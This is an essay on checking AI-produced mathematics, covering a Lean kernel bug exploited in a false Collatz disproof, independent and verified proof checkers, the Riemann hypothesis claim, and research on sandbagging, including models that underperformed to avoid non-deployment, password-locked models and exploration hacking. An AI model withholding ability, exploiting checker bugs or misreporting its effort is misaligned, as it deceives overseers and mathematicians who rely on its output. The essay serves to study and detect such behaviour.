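Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean bugs unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is compatible with these cases, because he is writing about an agent that decides to cheat. The DeepSeek model could be optimised against the checker without any such decision, because training rewarded whatever passed.

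### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In the summer of 2026, a false proof about the Collatz conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. People have tested the conjecture extensively without finding an exception.

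*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the fault was in Lean's kernel and had nothing to do with Collatz. He reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

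The official kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. The software that runs before the kernel makes this check, but code in a submission can bypass that software. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the bug could also be exploited against Comparator, so a user could have followed steps 1 to 4 and still accepted the result.

The disproof also passed nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but the version Kumar used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported and which was gone from the current version. A third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for this kind of definition follows the official kernel's and had the same bug.

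The evidence suggests that Kumar used the flaw deliberately. De Moura describes a proof built to trigger both bugs together. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, says that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" to help launch his company, which uses a rival checker that he co-wrote. The AI model's contribution is less clear. Kumar believes it is a coincidence that the nanoda bug had been reported just before, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. The case therefore shows what a person can do with a capable model, but not that a model tried to deceive anyone on its own initiative.

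The same post claims that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating. That may be true of this proof, whose sensational claim about a famous problem attracted people who looked for the trick. A false lemma in a million lines of code in a less popular field might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The post's author is betting that within a year a false proof of this kind will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

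### Are two checkers better than one?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, draws a pessimistic conclusion about independent checkers from the Collatz case. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no instance in which one detected a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't start.

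Isabelle follows another design, which goes back to Robin Milner in the 1970s. Theorems are a protected type of data that only the kernel can create. The system therefore doesn't need to store complete proofs, which saves a great deal of memory. Paulson also thinks that systems that store proofs tend to put too much code in the kernel, which leads to more bugs. But a sceptic can't run a second checker on a proof that wasn't stored, and Paulson readily admits that Isabelle has had bugs too.

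De Moura argues that independent kernels still work, because the false disproof needed two separate bugs and one of them was already gone from the current version of nanoda. The current version would have rejected the disproof, but the older one didn't, and its users had no way of knowing they needed to update.

How much a second kernel helps depends on whether the producer is searching for bugs. Suppose an honest author's long proof contains a mistake, and each of two kernels has an independent chance of one in 10,000 of missing it. Both will miss it with probability

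1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives roughly this reason for trusting separately written kernels: a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

A producer that searches for bugs can search each kernel separately, and the bugs it finds don't have to be the same. If it takes 1,000 hours of computing to find a bug in each kernel, the producer needs about 2,000 hours, plus the time to combine the two bugs in one proof. The second kernel therefore only about doubles the search time, even though it makes it 10,000 times less likely that a false proof is accepted by accident.

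Using more kernels helps even when the producer searches for bugs, because the producer needs a usable bug in every kernel. If each kernel has an independent 50% chance of containing a bug that the producer can find, the producer can defeat two kernels 25% of the time and five kernels about 3% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent. Programmers copy one another's designs, as with lean4lean, and an AI model that is good at finding bugs in one kernel is probably good at finding them in others. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports three more soundness problems that AI testing had uncovered by September. Each repair makes the next bug harder to find, but nobody knows how many are left.

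### Checkers that come with a proof

One solution is to prove that a checker can't accept a false proof. Breitner began work on this on 30 July, two days after the Collatz report. His first idea was a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple version of set theory as it ran. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but was too slow to be practical.

He then supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it wrote a checker called con-leche and a general proof of its correctness. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, one can interpret them all in set theory so that the theorems are true. So con-leche can't accept a proof of 0 = 1 unless set theory is contradictory, which would also undermine most of modern mathematics. This protects against both mistakes in the checker's design and flaws in Lean's logic. It doesn't slow down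 con-leche, which checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

De Moura warns that con-leche is "not bulletproof", because the software that turns its code into a running program may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. To get a false proof past both checkers, a producer would now have to exploit bugs in two unrelated sets of programming tools, which is much harder than exploiting two bugs in ordinary kernels.

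This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof. If that kernel has an undiscovered bug, the correctness proof might be wrong too. To exploit such a bug, an attacker would have needed to plant a flaw in con-leche, conceal it in the correctness proof, and then write a false theorem that uses it. Checking the correctness proof with other kernels makes this even harder.

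### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

These checkers got their first serious use within weeks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no written proof to referee. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself.

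The theorem, by contrast, takes up only a few lines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints Mathlib's definition: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros. The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean has to give it one, so the definition excludes that point.

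A reader also needs to know that Mathlib's zeta function is the right one. People with no stake in Alpöge's proof added the definition to Mathlib before his announcement. Loeffler and Stoll describe the project in a July 2025 journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions as part of it, so the definitions in this part of the library had already been used in real mathematics.

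Volunteers found another way to test the meaning. By combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formal result, they obtained Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than about

1.781 · n · ln(ln n).

For n = 10,080 the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,878. For n = 5,040 the sum is 19,344, slightly above the bound, which is why the inequality is stated only for larger n. A reader can understand this statement without knowing about complex numbers.

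Because the statement leaves so little room for error, most of the remaining risk is in the checking. If a theorem came with 50 new definitions, a reader would have to worry about each of them before worrying about the kernel.

### How far the checks got

Sutherland compiled the whole library on the day of the announcement. He used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the flaw that Trail of Bits reported, so compilation alone would not have been enough. He also confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. The file comparison rules out a submission that changes Mathlib so that the theorem means something easier to prove.

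The other checks fit the procedure above. The official kernel replayed all 175,187 modules and accepted them. Nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche after just over three. Lean4lean accepted every compiled module, although five timed out at first. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. Someone who saw only "failed" might have mistaken this for a rejection.

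A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, and expressed "full confidence" in the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export, and two tools had confirmed that the export proves Mathlib's statement.

The sources disagree about whether the official kernel had checked the export. The communities' statement lists it among the programs that had, but according to Maier, neither its run over the full export nor the kernel stage of Comparator had finished by the morning of 22 November. Perhaps other volunteers had finished a run that Maier did not know of, or the communities were counting the replay of the separate modules. The disagreement hardly affects the conclusion, because several other kernels had accepted the whole export.

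| Check | Collatz "disproof" | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Accepted, because of a bug | Accepted every module |
| Nanoda | Old version accepted, because of another bug | Accepted |
| Lean4lean | Had the official kernel's bug | Accepted |
| Con-leche and con-ron | Did not exist yet | Accepted |
| Outcome | Exposed after three days | No check had rejected it by 22 November |

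A suspicious reader can still find reasons to worry. Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before the kernel runs, and those checks would have stopped the Collatz disproof. Claude helped write the proof, wrote con-leche, and helped Sutherland run his tests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it had gone public the day before. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing.

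None of this makes a false proof likely. Nanoda and lean4lean do not come from Claude, and a kernel gives the same result whoever runs it. The theorem would be unproved only if the code contained something that got past all of these kernels, including two with correctness proofs. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero". That seems right within any margin mathematicians would normally care about, though it is a judgement about the checkers rather than a calculation.

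Shorter versions have since made the result easier to check. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two on 25 November, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and aims to be readable, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact one the next day and found no errors. The same company and model produced all three versions, so they are not independent discoveries. But a short proof has far fewer places to hide a trick, and a person can search 76,000 lines for unusual constructions without following the number theory.

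On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, several people had written to Vakil about problems they had found with the help of AI models. Brian Conrad, an expert in the field, had been reading the draft for months.

In early December, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) described Alpöge's proof as formally verified, though James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understood it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

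## Judging what the producer left out

Anyone can check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without asking why he or Claude wrote it, because the whole argument is in the files. If Claude had replied that it could find no proof, nobody would have had anything to check. The same is true when an AI referee reports no errors, or a producer says its theorem is the strongest it could get. Readers can't tell from such a report alone whether it is honest or the producer is sandbagging.

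### Why a failed search shows so little

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, distinguish the claim that a statement has a proof from the claim that it has none. One proof settles the first claim, but no list of failed attempts settles the second, because the second is about every possible proof. Logicians call these Σ1 and Π1 statements, respectively. Building on Alan Turing's work from 1936, Kang and Kim show that any program that proposes candidate proofs, checks each one, and gives up after a set number of failures will give up on infinitely many statements that do have proofs. A better program proves more statements before it gives up, but its giving up still doesn't show that no proof exists.

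That is true even of an honest program. A dishonest producer may also have found the proof and withheld it. In 2025, OpenAI's Noam Brown described a model that replied "no answer" to the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*, he welcomed this because the model had not made up a solution. He was very probably right that the model couldn't solve the problem, but the reply alone doesn't show it.

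Kang and Kim think that mathematics loses little here, because a failed search wastes only computing time and nobody takes it as evidence that no proof exists. But a failure may still lead a developer to conclude that a model is weak, an editor that a paper is sound, or a mathematician that a problem isn't worth her time.

Some negative claims can be certified. If a proof is formal, a kernel can check every step and settle whether it contains an error. An example can also show that a theorem cannot be improved. Heawood proved that five colours are enough for any map, and a map of four countries that all border one another shows that three are not enough. But nothing in Heawood's proof could show whether he had tried his hardest to prove that four are enough.

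An unexplained rejection doesn't come with checkable evidence either. Melissa Lee writes in Information Age that she asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's October manuscripts, and it called at least one of the well-known results "a serious hallucination". She doesn't quote a faulty step, so her readers can't check that verdict.

### Mathematicians who kept proofs to themselves

In the early sixteenth century, Scipione del Ferro found a way to solve a type of cubic equation and told only a few people before he died in 1526. Italian mathematicians competed for money and positions in public contests, so a secret method could be worth more than a published one. Niccolò Tartaglia rediscovered the method in 1535 and later told it to Gerolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it secret but published it in 1545.

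Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that he had a marvellous proof of what became his Last Theorem, but that the margin was too small for it. Most mathematicians now think he was mistaken, though we can't tell from the note. OpenAI put its readers in a similar position in October 2026, when it said that its model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically. According to Hindustan Times, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee sensibly wants to be convinced that the proof is correct first, but outsiders can't check it until the committee releases it.

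Once credit went to whoever published first, mathematicians risked losing it by withholding results. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out much of non-Euclidean geometry in private, and János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky got most of the credit because they published. An author who states a weaker theorem than she can prove risks seeing someone else publish the stronger one. Colleagues could usually believe an ambitious mathematician who said she had tried and failed, because she would have gained so much by succeeding.

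Referees never had the same career incentive. They are anonymous and rarely suffer for passing a flawed paper, so editors have relied on their conscientiousness and on later readers. An AI producer has no career to build. Its developer has a strong interest in impressive results, but whether the model does its best depends on its training and its users' instructions.

### What sandbagging would look like in mathematics

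| What the producer does | What the reader receives | Can she detect it from the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds a proof | A report of failure, or a poor attempt | No, because an honest failure can look the same |
| Proves a weaker theorem | A correct proof | Sometimes, if the argument proves more than the theorem claims |
| Steers away from a question | Correct work on something else | Not from the work itself, though a record of the conversation may help |
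| Passes a flawed paper as referee | A favourable report | Only the missed error, if someone else finds it |

Suppose a producer claims that n² + n is even whenever n is even. If it argues that n² + n = n(n + 1), and that one of two consecutive numbers must be even, the reader can see that this works for every whole number n. If it argues instead that n² and n are both even, so their sum is too, the proof is still correct but gives the reader no reason to suspect that the result also holds for odd n.

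Even in the first case, the producer may not have noticed that it proved more. A model that suggests an easier question may be giving good advice, as a thesis supervisor often does.

### Experiments on hidden ability

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested whether AI models can sandbag. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming AI, reports that they instructed a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, and readily gave the right answers under other instructions, which shows that a model can underperform when told to. The review also describes a test in which the model had something closer to a free choice. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. It then did worse, and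 wrote in its working notes that it needed to underperform.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Since the password restores the hidden ability, the researchers know what each model can do and can measure how much of that ability other methods recover. On tasks with long answers, including competition mathematics problems, further training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

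In one of their tasks, which resembled refereeing, the model had to explain a mistake that GPT-4 had planted in a computer program. Training on good explanations improved the locked model, but never to the level it reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, for instance because the hidden ability exceeds that of people, as would be the case with an open conjecture.

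In those experiments the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators who hadn't been told could find out. One team at the UK government's AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two were password-locked to imitate a weaker model, one on many tasks and the other on a single kind of computer-security exercise. The other three were honest, though two had odd writing habits. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

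After 160 hours, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident was fit for deployment was a sandbagger. They had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, but had also used probes, which are programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes pointed to the sandbagger the team missed, but the odd writing habits also triggered them, and the team didn't trust their results.

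One of the suspected models was only a small model made to look larger by extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected more of it, so they found its failures suspicious. A mathematician who overestimates an AI model could make the same mistake when it fails to prove her lemma.

The investigators then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on one correct example fully restored the performance of the sandbagger they had missed. They ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagger's security exercise. When the researchers tried it later, that model's score rose by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the training had taught the model something as well as uncovering what it hid. Training also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, including one by 10 points on science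 questions.

Such false alarms matter if few models sandbag. Suppose one model in 100 does, and training noticeably raises the score of every sandbagger and of one honest model in five. About 21 of the 100 models will then improve, but only one of them was sandbagging.

### Can more training remove it?

Developers who can't tell whether a model is sandbagging may still be able to train the behaviour away. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, by Ryd and colleagues, tests this with supervisors weaker than the model. A mathematician who can't fully check a model's proofs is in the same position. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics, science and programming problems, which it did up to 90% of the time. They then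 tried to restore its ability using two weaker models.

Training almost always failed when the model was rewarded for answers that a weaker model approved, because the stronger model learned to write convincing wrong answers. Training it first to imitate the weaker model's own answers, and then rewarding it, recovered between 88% and 99% of its full performance. The imitation broke its habit of answering wrongly, so it produced some correct answers that the rewards could reinforce.

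The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers let it tell the difference, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The model could answer correctly during training and go back to wrong answers afterwards.

A model might also prevent rewards from working by never producing the answers that would earn them, a behaviour that Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, call by that name. Suppose a model can prove certain theorems but submits a correct proof only once in a million attempts. In 64,000 attempts, the expected number of correct proofs is

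64,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.064,

so training will probably find nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reward-based training in this way on biology and AI-research tasks while still doing well on others. Programs that monitored the models' actions or working notes could detect them, as could slightly disturbing the models' internal numbers. Training on ordinary worked examples quickly restored the hidden abilities.

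*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models wrote in their working notes that they intended to underperform on programming tasks, then produced correct code anyway. The paper suggests that tests requiring a program that runs may be more reliable than multiple-choice tests. A program also checks Lean proofs, but a model can still withhold a proof by submitting nothing that compiles.

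Asking a model whether it sandbagged is a poor test. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. One of Meta's Llama models falsely confessed on three questions and a smaller Llama model did so on six, while three models from other developers made no false confessions.

Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss can check whether the patient scores worse than guessing would, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tries this test on AI models. Someone who knows nothing will get about half of 100 true-or-false questions right by guessing, and has less than a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, however, small models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. The test also can't work for proofs, because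 a model that doesn't know how to prove a theorem already scores zero, and a model that is hiding a proof can't score lower.

None of these experiments asked a model to write research proofs, and the models that reliably hid their abilities did so because researchers had trained or instructed them to. Jang and colleagues found that current leading models sometimes reason about holding back during training if they learn enough about their situation, but judged that the models seldom act on this reasoning. So there is little reason to suspect sandbagging when a model fails to prove a conjecture today, but there is also no tested way to rule it out.

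### Testing whether a producer is trying

As a precaution, a checker can mix problems with known answers among the open ones. If the producer can't tell them apart, it can't hold back on the open problems without also doing worse on the others. First Proof, the set of research problems in which Aletheia left four unanswered, shows how to prepare such problems. Its organisers had unpublished solutions, which they kept encrypted until the deadline. In the first round, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that by June the best model in a second round got six or seven of ten basically right.

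A model's score is only a lower bound on its ability, because a model can score badly on tasks it is able to do. The precaution also fails for famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, which any model trained on writing about mathematics will recognise.

Editors can test an AI referee's effort by planting errors, as Litvak did to measure how many errors such referees miss. Suppose an editor plants ten errors in a long proof. The referee reports eight of them, along with four genuine errors that she didn't know about. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the referee has found about 80% of them, so the proof contained about

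4 / 0.8 = 5

and one remains. But this estimate assumes that the referee reports everything it finds. A referee that wants to protect the proof can report the planted errors, and most of the genuine ones, and leave out the one that matters.

Planted errors are better at exposing a referee that always favours a certain producer. Suppose a referee normally finds 70% of planted errors but suppresses them all in proofs by a related model. If the editor plants one error in each of five such proofs, the referee will report none of them. An honest referee with the same 70% detection rate would report none with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, if its misses are independent.

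Competition from a rival producer can also give a model's developer a reason to seek a stronger result. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its best model to work on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. A mathematician can create similar competition on a small scale by promising to use whichever model's theorem is stronger, or by rewarding a second referee for each confirmed error that the first one missed. The theorems and errors can be checked, so she needn't trust either rival. But if neither finds anything more, she knows only that two models stopped at the same point. Like AI referees, they may share a weakness or a reason to hold back.

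Further training on the task worked best in the experiments, but only someone with access to the model can do it. It also needs good examples or a reliable way to recognise success. A proof assistant can reliably check formal proofs, but rewarding correct ones won't help if the model never submits any. If the trained model proves the theorem, nobody can easily tell whether it could have done so before the training.

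### The problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve

Organisations can also leave things out, even when their models hold nothing back. On 1 August 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI's Astra model had found solutions to ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, but that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* made the same complaint. OpenAI called the ten results "a selection" in its announcement, which Human Progress quotes. If the model had solved one in ten of the problems it tried at that price, each solution would have cost up to $20,000 with the failed attempts included.

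OpenAI disclosed a total of roughly 4,000 problems for the October manuscripts. Dividing the 372 families of results by that total gives a success rate of about 9%. The rate is rough because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it thought insignificant. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too, saying "that is how open science works," according to Infobae. OpenAI says there are thousands of them.

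The number of failures affects how far a reader should trust the successes. Suppose the model offers a proof for every problem, and the company publishes every proof that passes an internal check. The check accepts all correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. If 372 proofs pass, how many of them are right depends on how many problems the model tried.

| Problems tried | Wrong proofs among the 372 | Share that are right |
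|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 6 | 98% |
| 4,000 | about 37 | 90% |
| 20,000 | about 198 | 47% |

These figures are illustrative, and they matter less for results with a formal proof. But a reader who sees only the 372 successes can't tell which row applies. The number of attempts at each problem matters too. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

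A list of the failures would also show in which fields the model does badly, and whether it failed at problems that look easier than those it solved. Such a pattern could indicate sandbagging, though AI models are often uneven for innocent reasons. A mathematician who later solved one of the listed problems by a standard method would learn something about the model's limits. The prompt may have made the failures harder to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line of the prompt that told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open, which may discourage a model from reporting that it is stuck.

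A success rate means little unless someone fixes the list of problems in advance, because a model that may choose its question after finding an answer can succeed every time. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, relaying the *New York Times*, says that the results come from test sets of unsolved problems that OpenAI's team had created. Both accounts may be partly right.

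Outsiders can prevent this by choosing the problems themselves. OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems in the first round of First Proof and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), so readers could count the failures. But the company acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner. A company can also stay out of a test, as Anthropic did when it helped fund the second round but did not submit its model, Scientific American reports.

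The research institute Epoch AI maintains a fixed collection of open problems, which its *About FrontierMath* says can serve as a "denominator" for AI results in mathematics. Epoch has also run five models on a set of Erdős's problems. If a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* would presume that the later model is weaker at mathematics. That is the natural reading, but the later model could also have failed because of bad luck or because it was holding back.

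## Disclosure, reputation and responsibility for AI proofs

Only OpenAI knows how many problems its models have failed to solve, so readers need some reason to believe the figures it gives. When the producer was a mathematician, readers mostly relied on her reputation, which false claims or carelessness would have damaged. In 2026 companies published major proofs under their own names, and mathematicians had to decide what to ask of them instead.

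### What an author's name was good for

Fear of damaging their reputations gave mathematicians a reason to avoid errors, but an AI model has no reputation to lose. The company behind it does, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal of three manuscripts in October suggests that it cares about its reputation. But most of its customers and investors will never read a proof, and a sensational announcement may benefit the company more than a later correction harms it.

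Referees also used reputation to decide what to read first. Suppose 100 papers arrive and the referees have time for 20. Twenty of the papers are by authors who are right 90% of the time, and 80 are by authors who are right 30% of the time. If the referees read the first group, they will find 18 correct papers. If a company publishes all 100 under its own name, they can't tell the groups apart. There are 42 correct papers in the pile, and a random choice of 20 will on average include

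20 × 42/100 = 8.4

of them.

Formal proofs can help with part of this sorting. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl recalls that in 1913 G. H. Hardy took the time to decipher a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was then unknown, and recognised his brilliance. Experts can't do that for every AI-written manuscript. Riehl points out that if a manuscript comes with a formal proof, a mathematician only needs to understand the terms in the theorem. The mathematician still has to decide whether the theorem is worth their time, and an author's good reputation also used to help with that.

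A named author also had to answer questions. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), describes the usual norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it, and that they give talks to explain a major advance. A model can answer questions at any time, but outsiders can't question one that its developer hasn't released, and unreleased models produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the October manuscripts. The developer's staff can reply instead, but they may understand the proof no better than the person asking. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the author of the Navier–Stokes paper, and that the paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Readers with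 a question about a lemma can't tell from this who, if anyone, understands it.

Unlike most authors, a company can pay for a formal proof, publish the record of the model's work and fund outsiders to study the result. Readers would then depend less on the company's reputation, though they would still have to trust that the record was complete.

### Whose ideas were in the Navier–Stokes proof?

Mathematicians take responsibility for their results partly because they get credit for them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute about credit before most people had seen the mathematics.

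Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the equations of fluid flow with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic number theorist who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* reports that Alpöge describes this as a personal collaboration that had lasted a year. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that the two used both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

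Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then had their model complete the work with a single prompt. Scientific American quotes him as writing that this happened "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". Mint reports that he also accused the company of pressing him not to credit Alpöge, who works for an OpenAI competitor.

OpenAI agrees that it started on 1 September because of a rumour and later realised the rumour concerned these two. It finished and verified its proof on 6 September. It says it then offered them a joint announcement recognising their priority, because it believed they had solved the same problem. They had instead settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company denies that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's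 work.

Both sides therefore say that a rumour came first, but they disagree about what OpenAI learned from it. If the company heard only that someone had solved the problem, it would have learned that the problem was worth spending heavily on. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) on all the problems they attempted, which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. If the rumour also included the method, the model would have been given a mathematical idea, and mathematicians expect anyone who uses a colleague's idea to say so. Outsiders could tell which happened from the full prompt and the agents' first messages, if they could be sure that nothing was missing.

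Lean can't settle the dispute over credit, because the theorem is true whoever had the idea. But the dispute may affect how well mathematicians check proofs in future. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Quanta Magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 AI agents. If researchers fear that news of a half-finished proof will reach a company with that many agents, they may show drafts to fewer people and give fewer seminars. Authors have often found their errors by sharing drafts and giving seminars.

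Missing citations also make checking harder. A referee who knows where an idea comes from can compare the new argument with one that others have already studied. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten earlier results used existing ideas without properly citing them, although the company had claimed that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade.

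### The declarations and rules of 2026

On 2 June, before any of this, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They ask authors to disclose the AI systems and other software they used, give precise references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. They say that only human authors should be responsible for a paper's correctness and that AI systems should get no credit. They suggest that professional societies might require a human description of the central argument, formal verification, or an outside review before submission. They also ask mathematicians who collaborate with companies to follow the same standards.

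Many journals already had guidelines on disclosure. In January 2023 arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post papers before refereeing, told authors to report any significant use of AI text generators and not to list them as authors. It reminded them that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents. That month Springer Nature, which publishes the leading journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, also ruled out AI authors, because an author must be accountable for the work.

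These rules discourage carelessness, because somebody has to sign. They do less to limit the number of papers, and a dishonest author can leave things out of a disclosure. A company can also avoid the rules by publishing the paper itself, as OpenAI did with its Navier–Stokes proof. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also doesn't intend to claim the Millennium prize, which would have required a refereed publication and a two-year wait.

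Johannes Schmitt, a member of the Leiden working group, has tried a much fuller kind of disclosure. In a paper on a problem that he says GPT-5 solved by itself, he labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that this takes a lot of time and that the line between human and AI work isn't always clear. Both points are fair, but a checker can do without the labels. The transcripts are more useful to her because they may show how many attempts the model made and what feedback it received.

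In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman shares the declaration's values but thinks its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics. The refusal to credit AI systems may be an example, since crediting only humans doesn't make a proof more reliable. Making a human responsible for the proof can make it more reliable if that person then checks it.

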